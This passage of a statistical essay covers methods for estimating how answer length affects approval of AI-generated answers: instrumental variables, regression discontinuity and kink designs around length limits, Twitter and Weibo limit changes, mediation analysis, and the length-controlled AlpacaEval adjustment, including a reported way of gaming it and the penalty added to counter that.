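A hidden instruction is still a reasonable instrument if the developer asks the model to keep every point, checks that it did, and reports bounds.

### Settings, budgets, models and repeated samples

A verbosity setting is a valid instrument only if the developer randomises it, because users who choose short answers differ from those who choose long ones. Randomising the default works even if some users change it. Suppose the "short" default removes 100 words and lowers approval by 2 points. If a quarter of users switch back, the average cut falls to 75 words and the loss of approval to 1.5 points, so the estimated effect is still 2 points per 100 words. The analysis must compare users by the default they received, not the setting they ended up with.

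A setting that works by adding a hidden instruction has all the weaknesses of that instruction. A visible setting has further weaknesses, because readers who see the label "concise" may judge the answer by a different standard, and those who have to change the default may be annoyed. A change that users cannot see would avoid both problems.

Token budgets cap how much a model may generate. In the constructed example, a random cap of 300 words leaves thin answers unchanged and cuts the last 100 words from thorough ones. If those words made them thorough, their approval falls from 68% to 46%. The estimate is then 22 points per 100 words, because it attributes the loss of content to length. Telling the model about the budget in advance lets it plan a complete answer, but it may leave out points. For a model that reasons before answering, a budget that includes the reasoning can also make the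 answer less accurate. Budgets are better suited to estimating the effect of imposing a limit than the effect of length.

Random assignment to models, as on Arena or in Meta's tests, usually has a strong first stage but clearly violates exclusion, since models differ in much more than length. If one model in the constructed example wrote all the thin answers and another wrote all the thorough ones, the ratio would be 12, the same as the raw slope.

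Published win rates show that using the choice of model as an instrument for length can give estimates with opposite signs. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists average lengths and win rates for models that answered the same 805 instructions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters and won 15.8% of comparisons with the baseline. Claude 3 Opus averaged 1,388 characters and won 29.0%, so comparing these two models gives an estimated gain of 5.3 percentage points per 100 characters. Guanaco 13B averaged 1,774 characters and won 3.5%, so comparing it with the same GPT-4 gives an estimated loss of 1.9 points per 100 characters. Adding more models would help only if their other qualities were unrelated to how much they write, which is unlikely when developers train for both.

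A developer can remove differences between models and prompts by generating several answers to the same prompt with one model and showing each user one at random. But the answers vary in content as well as length, and a longer one may include an extra example or correct an error. If the model sometimes gave a thin 200-word answer and sometimes a thorough 400-word one, comparing them would again yield 12 points per 100 words. The analyst still needs a way to hold content fixed.

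Researchers could also search for new instruments systematically. Han had GPT-4 play the person making a decision and list factors that would influence the decision but affect the outcome only through it. Empirical economists who rated the suggestions considered some of them novel and at least as valid as the most established instruments in their fields. The method might be harder to apply to length, because any factor that changes the number of words also changes the words themselves.

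### The verbosity prompts of 2024

Dubois and colleagues ran an early test of how much length instructions change win rates. They asked six models to answer with as much detail as possible, or as concisely as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and compared the win rates with those of the models' standard answers. GPT-4 Turbo judged every answer against GPT-4 Turbo's standard answer.

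| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose | Verbose minus concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% | 13.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% | 5.4 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 0.9 |

Each model answered the same instructions under all three prompts, so differences in difficulty can't explain the changes in win rates. The table gives the effects on win rates, τ, but we can't calculate the ratio without the effects on length, and the paper reports average lengths only for the standard answers. Alpaca's gain could be small because the prompts hardly changed the length of its answers, or because its longer answers still lost to a much stronger model.

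We can roughly estimate the ratio by assuming how much the concise prompt shortened answers. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, standard GPT-4 answers to these instructions averaged 364 words. If the concise prompt halved that, GPT-4 Turbo lost 27.1 points over 182 words, or about 15 points per 100 words. A cut of one third would give 22 points per 100 words, and a cut of two thirds would give 11. These estimates are of the same order as the difference between the two shortest length ranges in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which was 12.7 points per 100 words.

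These figures combine the effects of length and content. The verbose prompt includes a request for detail, which is content, and the concise prompt leaves the choice of necessary information to the model. Hu and colleagues attributed the effect of similar prompts mainly to information, so a large part of the 41.4-point range probably comes from the answers' content.

The figures also describe an AI judge's preferences. AlpacaEval reports that, in tests of an earlier version of the benchmark, the GPT-4 judge chose the longer answer 68% of the time when the lengths clearly differed, and crowd workers did so 64% of the time. These similar rates don't show that people would respond to the prompts in the same way, because both are raw associations and the human one comes from only 16 workers. When Bharadwaj and colleagues kept content more nearly constant, human raters and AI judges disagreed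 about verbosity.

### Perceived length

Perceived length, as distinct from word count, is hard to study because readers differ in patience and interest, which affect both how long a text feels and whether they approve of it. Causation can also run the other way, since disliking an answer may make it feel longer.

Imai and Nakamura propose using a feature's actual value as an instrument for its perceived value. For length, researchers would randomly show readers a short or long version of an answer with the same content, record their approval, and then ask how long the answer seemed. Because the version is assigned at random, it is unrelated to readers' patience, so the analyst can estimate the effect of perceived length using only the variation that the assignment causes.

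Suppose that 35% of readers describe the 200-word version in the constructed example as long and 75% describe the 400-word version that way. Approval is 4 points higher for the longer version, so the ratio is

4 / (0.75 − 0.35) = 10 points

The instrumental-variable estimate is the effect of judging an answer to be long, among readers whose judgment depends on the version they receive. This interpretation requires that no reader would call the short version long and the long version short.

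Exclusion now means that actual length affects approval only through perceived length, which is doubtful because extra words take time to read even if the reader doesn't notice them. If the extra reading lowers approval by 1 point, the true effect of perceiving the answer as long is (4 + 1) / 0.4 = 12.5 points, and the ratio understates it. A yes-or-no question about length creates a similar problem, since an answer may seem longer to a reader who still wouldn't call it long. Asking readers to estimate the number of words would capture more of these changes.

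Another option is to keep the text identical and randomise its layout, for example by varying the column width. This could change how long an answer looks. The layout would be the instrument, although a column width that makes the text look shorter might also make it easier or harder to read.

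## Using length limits: discontinuities, kinks and rule changes

Many products limit how long an answer can be, and these limits can provide evidence about the effect of length even if the developer never randomised anything. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just below and just above a cutoff, such as answers that would have had 495 and 505 words without a 500-word limit.

### Comparing both sides of a cutoff

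*Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) describes an early application of the method to Head Start, a US social programme. In 1965 the government helped the 300 poorest counties to apply for Head Start funding. Jens Ludwig and Douglas Miller compared child mortality in counties just above and just below the poverty cutoff, because the helped counties differed from the rest in many ways and comparing all helped and unhelped counties would have been misleading.

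The variable that determines who receives the treatment is the running variable, X. For a length limit it is would-be length, the length an answer would have had if no limit applied. The main assumption is continuity, which means that average potential outcomes, with and without the treatment, change smoothly with X at the cutoff c. Longer answers may well be more thorough, as long as thoroughness does not jump at exactly 500 words. Any jump in approval at the cutoff is then an effect of the rule:

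effect at c = (limit of E[Y | X = x] as x falls to c) − (limit of E[Y | X = x] as x rises to c)

To estimate the jump, the analyst fits a separate straight line on each side,

Y = a + b(X − c) + error

using only answers whose would-be length is within some distance of the cutoff, called the bandwidth. The intercept a is the predicted approval at the cutoff, so the difference between the two intercepts estimates the jump. A wide bandwidth brings in more votes, but a straight line may fit them badly. A narrow one reduces that error but leaves fewer votes. Cattaneo and Titiunik advise against choosing the bandwidth by hand and recommend formulas that balance the two problems. Even with a good bandwidth, the usual 95% interval may contain the true effect only about 80% of the time because it ignores the remaining curvature, so they recommend an interval that corrects for it.

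The design is sharp if every case follows the rule and fuzzy if some do not, perhaps because paying users are exempt. In a fuzzy design, the analyst divides the jump in approval by the jump in the treatment, which amounts to using the cutoff as an instrument. In both designs, the estimate describes only answers close to the cutoff, so a 500-word limit provides no direct evidence about the effect of padding a 200-word answer.

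### Why a cap produces a kink

An ordinary cap does not make length jump. It delivers the smaller of two numbers:

words shown = min(would-be length, cap)

With a cap of 500 words, an answer that would have had 501 words loses one word. Displayed length rises one for one with would-be length up to the cap, then stays at 500. Because only the slope changes at the cap, the effect of length has to be estimated from a change in the slope of approval there, using a regression kink design.

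In the constructed example, would-be lengths have so far taken only a few values. Suppose now that they range from 400 to 600 words, and that the share of thorough answers rises steadily from 0 at 400 words to 1 at 600. Suppose too that answers over the cap end by repeating earlier points, so the cap removes words but no content, and that readers don't mind the cut.

| Would-be length | Words shown under the cap | Approval without a cap | Approval with the cap |
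|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 48% | 48% |
| 500 | 500 | 60% | 60% |
| 600 | 500 | 72% | 70% |

Below the cap, approval rises 12 points per 100 words of would-be length, 2 for the words themselves and 10 for the thoroughness that comes with them. Above the cap the thoroughness still increases but the words do not, so approval rises by only 10. Dividing the change in the slope of approval by the change in the slope of length gives the effect of 100 words:

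(10 − 12) / (0 − 1) = 2 points

The 10 points for thoroughness cancel because they contribute equally to both slopes.

Card, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Inference on Causal Effects in a Generalized Regression Kink Design*, analyse a rule of the same form. Austrian unemployment benefits are proportional to previous earnings up to a maximum. Earnings affect how long people stay unemployed for many reasons, but only the benefit formula should have a kink at the earnings level where benefits reach the maximum. Using the kinks at the maximum and minimum benefits, they found that more generous benefits had a relatively large effect on how long people stayed unemployed.

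A jump in approval at a cap measures the harm of being cut off, not the effect of length. If readers penalise an unfinished answer by 5 points, approval falls from 60% to 55% at 500 words, although the number of words shown hardly changes. Length cannot explain that fall, and dividing it by a length difference of zero is meaningless. The change in slope still correctly estimates the effect of length if every cut causes the same 5-point harm. If the harm also grows by 2 points for every 100 words removed, the slope above the cap is 8 and the estimate doubles to 4. The jump can also be hard to separate from the kink, because an answer that overruns by one word loses only that word, while one that overruns by 20 may lose the end of a sentence. The harm would then build up steeply over the first few words past the cap. A donut-hole check leaves out the answers closest to the cutoff to test how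 much they influence the result.

A visible cut can greatly lower an answer's scores, at least from AI judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, compared the scores of 35 truncated answers with those of 365 complete ones. All five judges scored the truncated answers lower for following instructions, by 0.17 to 0.68. They disagreed about other qualities. For relevance, four judges scored the truncated answers 0.37 to 0.55 lower, while Granite gave them 0.979 and the complete answers 0.992. All the truncated answers came from one small model, so its weaknesses may explain part of these gaps.

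### Replacing long answers with shorter ones

A different rule does make length jump. Suppose the product replaces every answer over 500 words with a version that is 200 words shorter and has the same content. The length users see then falls from 500 words to 300 at the cutoff. Half of the answers on each side are thorough, so the drop in approval from 60% to 56% comes from length alone. Dividing the 4 points by the 200-word difference gives the true effect, 2 points per 100 words.

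This rule also needs far fewer votes than a cap. The table assumes independent votes, spread evenly within 100 words of the cutoff, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level. The first row is for an experiment that shortens randomly chosen 500-word answers to 300 words.

| Design | What the analyst has to detect | Votes needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Random shortening by 200 words | Difference of 4 points | 2,400 |
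| Replacement above a cutoff | Jump of 4 points | 9,500 |
| Cap | Change of 2 points in the slope per 100 words | 110,000 |

With a bandwidth of 50 words, the kink design would need about four times as many votes within that narrower range. *Linear programming approach to nonparametric inference under shape restrictions* (2021) attributes the wide intervals of kink designs to their reliance on slopes, and proposes narrowing them with assumptions about the shape of the curve. One such assumption might be that approval never falls as would-be length rises, but it should come from outside the data. A developer who can choose the rule would do better to randomise the shortening, so these designs are most useful when a limit is already in place and there are many votes.

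Lost content inflates both estimates, as it does with a brevity instruction:

| Rule | Content lost | Change in approval at the cutoff | Estimate per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | None | Slope falls from 12 to 10 | 2 |
| Cap | 10% of answers become thin for each 100 words removed | Slope falls from 12 to 8 | 4 |
| Cap | Everything beyond what a natural 500-word answer contains | Slope falls from 12 to 0 | 12 |
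| Replacement | None | Level drops by 4 | 2 |
| Replacement | 10% of answers become thin | Level drops by 6 | 3 |

In the third row, a truncated answer is only as thorough as one that naturally ended at 500 words, so approval stays at 60% however long the answer would have been without the limit. The kink design then gives the same raw slope of 12 points that it was meant to correct. The third row probably describes a hard token limit better than the first, because models don't usually fill the end of a long answer with pure repetition.

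The position of the measured content also matters. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) studied whether answers included certain disclosures, which could come at the end of a sentence. Using a token limit to control length would have cut some of them off and created the effect under study. The researchers instead asked for answers of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters and set the token limit high enough that no answer reached it.

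### Finding the would-be length

Both designs require knowing how long each answer would have been without the limit, and a hard cap prevents this from being recorded. Every answer that reaches a 500-word cap is logged as 500 words, whether it would have had 510 or 5,000. The simplest remedy is to let the model finish every answer and apply the limit only to what the reader sees.

If the model has already stopped, a developer can run the same prompts again with a higher limit. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) did this with 1,000 prompts. A limit of 1,024 tokens had truncated 41% of the answers from one training stage of the open model OLMo 3. With a limit of 3,400 tokens, 26% were still incomplete. The higher limit would be enough for a kink analysis at 1,024 tokens, which needs exact would-be lengths only near the cap. But the second run has to reproduce the first answer and continue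 it. If it produces a new answer, the new length is only a rough guide to the old one. Card and colleagues show that the kink in the treatment disappears if every value of the running variable contains some error, so the method needs at least some exact values.

The running variable should be in the same units as the limit. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) applied a limit of 1,000 tokens to both English and Norwegian answers. The collection scripts did not log why each answer had stopped, but a later check found 110 answers without final punctuation, 69% of them in Norwegian. Norwegian words tend to take more tokens, so the limit probably allowed fewer words in Norwegian. If the running variable were would-be length in words, the cutoff would therefore differ between the two languages. Measuring would-be length in tokens avoids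 this, and the number of words shown can still be the treatment.

Applying the limit at the point of display can also change how answers are delivered. The system can't detect that an answer exceeds 500 words until the model has written that much, so it may show short answers as the model writes them and replacements all at once. In *Worth the Wait?*, identical text won 57% of its decisive votes when voters saw it as a fresh answer and 29% when the site replayed a stored copy that appeared at once. If delivery changes at the cutoff, the effect of delivery could be much larger than the 4 points due to length. Answers on both sides of the cutoff therefore need the same delay and style of delivery.

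### Bunching and other warning signs

Writers who know about a limit write to fit it, so an answer that would have had 520 words may have 495 and fall below the cutoff instead of above it. This would bias the replacement design in the example if it raised the share of thorough answers just below the cutoff from 50% to 60%. Approval just below the cutoff would then be 62%, the drop would be 6 points, and the estimate would be 3 points per 100 words.

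The usual check is a density test, which the economist Justin McCrary proposed in 2008. It tests for a jump in the number of cases at the cutoff. A simpler version compares the number of answers on each side of the cutoff within a narrow window. If 1,000 answers had between 491 and 510 words and 560 of them had 500 or fewer, chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than once in 1,000 times. A kink design also requires that the slope of the density not change at the cap.

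A language model that follows length instructions loosely may not produce such an obvious pile-up, because its adjusted answers would spread over a range that a density test might not flag. An adjusted answer can also differ from a natural answer of the same length. In *Remembered as Brief*, answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote after a cue to be brief were 10 percentage points more likely to miss critical items than uncued answers of the same length (95% interval 3 to 17). Keeping the limit out of the model's instructions prevents the model from adjusting its answers, unless developers trained it with the limit in force.

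Covariate balance is a second check. Characteristics that the limit can't have affected, such as the topic of the prompt or the user's past activity, should not jump at the cutoff, and in a kink design their slope should not change there either. If programming questions suddenly become more common above a 500-word cutoff, something other than the limit differs between the two sides.

Placebo cutoffs test whether the method finds effects where none can exist. The analyst repeats the analysis at 430 or 570 words, using answers from only one side of the real cutoff to keep out its effect. This matters most for kink designs, because any natural curve can look like a kink. In the word-range experiment by Hu and colleagues, which had no cap, the gain per 100 words fell from 8.2 points just below an average of 541 words to 5.1 just above it. Treating 541 words as a cap and fitting a straight line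 on each side would give an estimated effect of 3.1 points per 100 words, more than the true effect in the constructed example.

Economists have run into this problem too. Peter Ganong reports in a 2014 blog post, *Estimating discontinuity in slope of a response function*, that a placebo test he developed with Simon Jäger substantially changed the findings of two kink studies. One was the paper by Card and colleagues, then still under review.

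Traffic without a limit is a better comparison than placebo cutoffs alone because it shows how approval normally curves around 500 words. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) develops this idea for cases that bunch at a kink, using a group that does not face the kink to estimate what would have happened without it. The difference between the two groups should be smooth away from the kink, so an unexplained jump or bend in that range is evidence that the comparison is unsuitable.

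### "Show more" buttons

Many sites show only the beginning of a long text and hide the rest behind a button. This fold has two advantages over a cap on length. The full text exists, so the site can record its exact length, and an AI model can generate the text without information about the fold.

Visible length can have a kink or a jump at a threshold, depending on how the site truncates text. When the Chinese social network Weibo raised its limit from 140 characters to 2,000, the feed still showed only the first 140 characters of each post, followed by a "See All" button (Marbridge Consulting, *Sina Weibo Expands Character Limit for All Users from 140 to 2,000*, 2016). Visible length therefore rose with post length up to 140 characters and then stayed constant, which is a kink. If a site instead shows answers of up to 500 words in full but only the first 300 words of longer ones, visible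 length drops by 200 words just past the threshold, which is a jump.

Some readers will open the full text, so the second rule gives a fuzzy design. Suppose that in the constructed example 40% of readers click, and that the hidden words only repeat earlier points. The average reader just above the cutoff then sees 120 fewer words and approval drops by 2.4 points, which again gives 2 points per 100 words. But readers can also tell from the button that the answer is long, and they have to click to read the rest. If this lowers approval by another point, the estimate rises to 3.4 / 1.2 = 2.8. It would rise further if the hidden words made new points, because readers who don't click would miss them. A fold is therefore better evidence about the effect of folding an answer than about the effect of its length.

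### Twitter's move to 280 characters

No published study appears to use a regression discontinuity or kink design to examine the length of AI answers. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) applies regression discontinuity to language models, but its cutoff determines which word fragments enter a model's vocabulary. The closest evidence on length limits comes from studies of two social networks that relaxed their limits, and neither study uses a regression discontinuity in length.

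On 7 November 2017, Twitter doubled its limit from 140 characters to 280. *How Constraints Affect Content* (Gligorić, Anderson and West, 2018) compared tweets of 136 to 140 characters from before and after the change. Many writers had squeezed the earlier tweets to fit the limit, while the later ones were far below it. One comparison used equal numbers of tweets from each user in the two periods, and another used equal numbers with each set of hashtags. The paper also compared tweets of 91 to 100 characters, which neither limit should have affected.

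| Tweets compared | Retweeted at least once, before | Retweeted at least once, after |
|---|---|---|
| 136–140 characters, same users | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| 136–140 characters, same hashtags | 28.8% | 29.9% |
| 91–100 characters, same users | 19.1% | 18.7% |

For the same users, squeezed tweets did 1.2 points better than later tweets of equal length. The shorter tweets also did 0.4 points better before the change than after it, which leaves about 0.8 points attributable to the limit. The comparison by hashtag shows the opposite effect, and the share of tweets that received at least one "favorite" barely changed in either comparison. Gligorić and colleagues call the result initial evidence that the limit improved tweets, and it supports no stronger claim.

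Because length is the same in both periods, the study estimates the effect of writing under pressure from a limit, not the effect of length. This effect is mixed with a change in who writes tweets of this length. For example, a user with a lot to say might have squeezed it into 140 characters in October and used 200 in December. Other things can also change between the periods. Squeezed tweets contained 0.53 contractions on average, compared with 0.44 later, but contractions fell just as much in the shorter tweets, from 0.39 to 0.29, so the limit probably did not cause that difference. Cattaneo and Titiunik note that researchers sometimes present such before-and-after studies as regression discontinuities with the date as the running variable, but that these studies are hard to reconcile with the traditional design.

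Twitter's data can also be used to test a method for estimating how long tweets would have been without a limit. Its engineers found that tweet lengths followed a smooth log-normal curve, apart from a spike near 140 characters. They fitted the curve to the rest of the data and used the excess near the limit to estimate how many tweets the limit affected. *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* (Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculation on a 1% sample of tweets from 2017 to 2019 and compared it with what users later wrote.

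| | Web | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share affected by the 140-character limit, before the change | 18.4% | 9.1% |
| Share longer than 140 characters, after the change | 24.8% | 10.9% |
| Estimated share affected by the 280-character limit, after the change | 6.9% | 2.6% |

The estimate was about right for the first few weeks. Then users began to write more long tweets, and on the web their share took about six months to settle, well above the estimate. A new spike also appeared at 280 characters. The fitted curve reflected people's old writing habits, which the new limit changed. Even a perfect curve would describe only the overall distribution, but a kink design needs the length each text would have had without the limit.

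### Weibo's phased extension

Weibo planned to let paying members write up to 2,000 characters from 28 January 2016 and everyone else a month later, according to the South China Morning Post. Other users did not get the new limit until November. *Too Long, Didn't Read?* (Wang and Greenwood, 2025) uses the months in between for a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing the change among paying members with the change among similar users who still had the old limit. The analysis assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if the limit had not changed.

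They found that members who were already active posted more and that posts received more likes. In a check that used a shorter period, the gap in likes between the groups did not differ significantly across the months before the extension. Likes were roughly 12% to 13% higher in the second and third months after it began. Daily posts rose by about 3% to 6%. Both estimates are based on logarithms, taken after adding one to each count to allow for zeros.

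The extension is not a valid instrument for length. The exclusion restriction fails because the extension also changed how often people posted, and may have changed what they wrote about and how carefully. *Does Length Impact Engagement?* (Wang and Greenwood, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found that the extension lengthened the average post by only 2 characters. Dividing the later estimate for likes by that figure would imply about 6% more likes per character, which is not believable. Wang and Greenwood interpret the extra likes as a sign of better content.

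A small experiment in their appendix suggests that a limit can affect even texts far below it. Among 142 participants, 27% posted something under a limit of 140 characters and 45% under a limit of 2,000. The posts averaged 43 and 59 characters respectively, so most people in both groups wrote well below their limit. Those with the higher limit also wrote faster, at 1.31 seconds per character against 1.81. Only 51 people completed the task, and the two limits may have attracted different kinds of writers. But if the pattern is real, texts below a cutoff differ from what people would write without a limit.

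A regression discontinuity misses this kind of adaptation because it compares cases that all face the same rule. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) proposes randomising the cutoff. For example, a developer could tell the model about a 400-word limit in some conversations and a 600-word limit in others, chosen at random. The jump at each limit would measure the effect of exceeding it, and the difference between the groups would help to measure how the model adapts. The second estimate needs a further assumption, such as rank invariance, which here means that the prompts with the longest answers under one limit would also have the longest under the other. Researchers can check this by running the same prompts under both limits, whereas they can't observe the same person under two limits at once.

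## Measuring how much of an advantage runs through length

When a new model wins more votes than the old one and also writes longer answers, its developer will want to know how much of the gain comes from the extra length. Randomly assigning users to models measures the total gain but not the part due to length. Length is a mediator here, a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. A new model or system prompt affects approval partly by changing how much the reader has to read.

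In the constructed example, suppose the old model is thorough in 25% of its answers and the new one in 75%, and the new model is thorough wherever the old one was. The old model then has a 50% approval rate and averages 250 words per answer, while the new one has a 62% approval rate and averages 350 words. Of the 12-point gain, 2 points come from the extra 100 words. The other 10 come from content, because thoroughness adds 20 points and half the prompts now get a thorough answer instead of a thin one.

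### Direct and indirect effects

Write m = 0 for the old model and m = 1 for the new one. W(m) is the length of model m's answer to a prompt, and Y(m, w) is the response a reader would give to model m's answer if an editor restated it in w words. Combining each model's content with each model's lengths gives four approval rates:

| | At the old model's lengths | At the new model's lengths |
|---|---|---|
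| Old model's content | 50% | 52% |
| New model's content | 60% | 62% |

Logs contain only the 50% and the 62%. The effects analysts try to estimate are differences between cells of this table, or between similar cells in which length is fixed.

| Effect | Definition | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(1, W(1)) − Y(0, W(0))] | 62 − 50 = 12 points |
| Controlled direct | E[Y(1, w) − Y(0, w)] | 10 points at any length w |
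| Natural direct | E[Y(1, W(0)) − Y(0, W(0))] | 60 − 50 = 10 points |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(1, W(1)) − Y(1, W(0))] | 62 − 60 = 2 points |

The controlled direct effect is the difference in outcome between the new and old models when every answer has the same number of words. The natural direct effect is the difference when each of the new model's answers has the length of the old model's answer to the same prompt. The natural direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect, because Y(1, W(0)) appears in both with opposite signs and cancels.

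If extra words raise approval more for one model than for the other, "the share that runs through length" has more than one correct value. In the earlier variant of the example, extra words did nothing for thin answers and added 4 points per 100 words to thorough ones. If the approval rates of the answers as written stay the same, the top row of the first table becomes 50% and 50%, and the bottom row 58% and 62%. Cutting the new model's answers to the old lengths would remove 4 of the 12 points, which is the figure a developer needs when planning to condense those answers. Stretching the old model's answers to the new lengths would gain nothing, which is the relevant result for a developer who hopes to improve that model by padding. The controlled direct effect also changes with the chosen length, from 8 points at 200 words to 12 at 400.

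### What each effect requires

Randomly assigning the model is enough to estimate the total effect. Estimating the controlled direct effect also requires that no unrecorded variable affect both length and approval among answers by the same model, because length is not randomly assigned. The recorded variables can include some that the model changes, such as content, but these need special handling.

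The natural effects usually need a stricter condition, which is that the model changes nothing, recorded or not, that affects both length and approval. Researchers have to assume this because the natural effects combine the new model's content with the old model's length, and the two never occur together. Similarly, a doctor can't give a patient a drug along with the blood pressure the patient would have had without it.

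Content violates the condition because the new model has more to say, which takes more words and also appeals to readers. A perfect record of content would therefore let us identify the controlled direct effect, but not the natural effects without further assumptions. With text, unlike in medicine, an editor can often produce the missing combination by restating the new model's answer in as many words as the old model used.

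### What a regression would conclude

The simplest mediation analysis regresses approval on the model and the length:

Y = a + d × m + b × (words / 100) + error

The coefficient d is meant to be the direct effect, and b times the difference in mean length the indirect effect. In the constructed example, 200-word answers have 44% approval and 400-word answers have 68%, whichever model wrote them, so the regression gives b = 12 points per 100 words and d = 0. The models' mean lengths differ by 100 words, which makes the estimated indirect effect 12 points, the entire difference in approval between the models. The true indirect effect is 2 points.

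The earlier variant, in which thin and thorough answers overlap at 300 words, shows what can be learned from a record of content. Each model's mean length and approval rate are unchanged.

| What the regression includes | Points per 100 words | Credited to length | Left for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and length | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Also a label for thoroughness that is right 80% of the time | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
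| Also a perfect record of thoroughness | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The last column is the 12-point total minus the points credited to length. It is not the coefficient on the model, which is zero in the bottom row because the new model is better only by being more thorough and longer. An analyst who took that zero for the direct effect would wrongly conclude that the new model has no advantage at equal length. The correct procedure, called sequential g-estimation, is to estimate the coefficient on length with content in the regression, then subtract length's contribution from every vote and compare the two models without adjusting for content.

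A different problem arises when the outcome affects length. *Remembered as Brief* used a regression on 5,000 answers to study why a cue that the user prefers short answers makes models miss critical items. Compared with uncued answers of the same length, cued answers by DeepSeek V4 Pro were 6 percentage points more likely to miss them (95% interval 0 to 11), and those by GLM-5.3 Flash were 4 points more likely (−1 to 9). The paper concludes that the cue causes omissions mostly by making answers shorter. But omitting an item also shortens an answer, so length is partly a result of the omissions. The regression shows an association between the two and doesn't establish that brevity caused the omissions.

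### A sensitivity analysis

An analyst with no record of content can still work out how much the answer depends on it. Let v be the number of points that thorough content adds at a given length, and let g be the increase in the share of thorough answers for each extra 100 words, among answers by the same model. The regression's slope b then overstates the true effect β by v × g:

β = b − v × g

Length's contribution to the 12 points is β times the 100-word difference between the models. The table shows this contribution for several guesses about v and g.

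| Value of thorough content (v) | g = 0.25 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12 | 12 |
| 10 points | 9.5 | 7 |
| 20 points | 7 | 2 |
| 24 points | 6 | 0 |

The true values are 20 and 0.5. An analyst could estimate g by having people grade a few hundred answers for thoroughness. Estimating v is harder and requires an experiment comparing elaborated answers with padded ones of equal length. Without such evidence, the votes are compatible with length explaining all of the advantage or none of it.

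It is often easier to take β from a separate experiment. Suppose one that shortened randomly chosen answers estimated β at 2 points per 100 words, with an interval of 0.6 to 3.4. Length then accounts for 0.6 to 3.4 of the 12 points, or 5% to 28% of the gain, ignoring the sampling error in the models' mean lengths. This assumes that an extra word has the same effect in both models' answers and that the experiment covered similar prompts and lengths.

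### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues added a mediation analysis to AlpacaEval to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They treated length as an unwanted mediator and aimed to estimate the controlled direct effect, following the statistician Tyler VanderWeele.

They modelled the probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x as

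σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × h_x )

Here σ is the logistic function. The first two terms are the general strengths of the two models. In the middle term, Δ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight on length for this pair of models. Because tanh flattens out for large values, an answer that is already much longer gains little from additional length. In the last term, h_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ values let models differ in how well they handle difficult instructions.

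The instruction difficulties come from a joint fit to all the models on the leaderboard. The other coefficients come from a separate fit for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. The benchmark computes the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions. The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 60% into 40%.

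A developer could game this adjustment by cutting every answer to a few characters except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They therefore added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length. The penalty lowered the gamed score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one.

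The adjustment greatly reduced the benchmark's sensitivity to verbosity for GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline. Its win rates under prompts for concise and verbose answers had ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and after the adjustment they ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The other models show a more mixed picture:

| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose | Verbose minus concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
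| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% | 9.7 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 4.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 2.3 |

For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues measure sensitivity relative to each model's average score. The adjustment raised that average for most models, and sensitivity by this measure fell from about 25% to 10%. The verbose prompt asked for detail, and if the judge valued that detail, the win rate should still differ between prompts at equal length, so a remaining gap is not necessarily a fault.

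The regression has no variable for content, so it can be wrong in the same way as the simple one. Suppose the old and new models of the constructed example compete on the same prompts. On half of the prompts, the new model gives a thorough answer that is 200 words longer than the old model's thin one. On the rest, the two answers have the same content and length, and each wins half the time. With the difficulty term left out, the regression predicts a 50% win rate at equal length, because only pairs with equal content have equal length. The adjustment would remove the new model's whole advantage, although five sixths of it comes from better answers.

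### Why a better correlation does not settle the matter

Dubois and colleagues support the adjustment mainly by showing that it raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The increase was not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07), but it is useful to a developer who wants to predict Arena's rankings cheaply.

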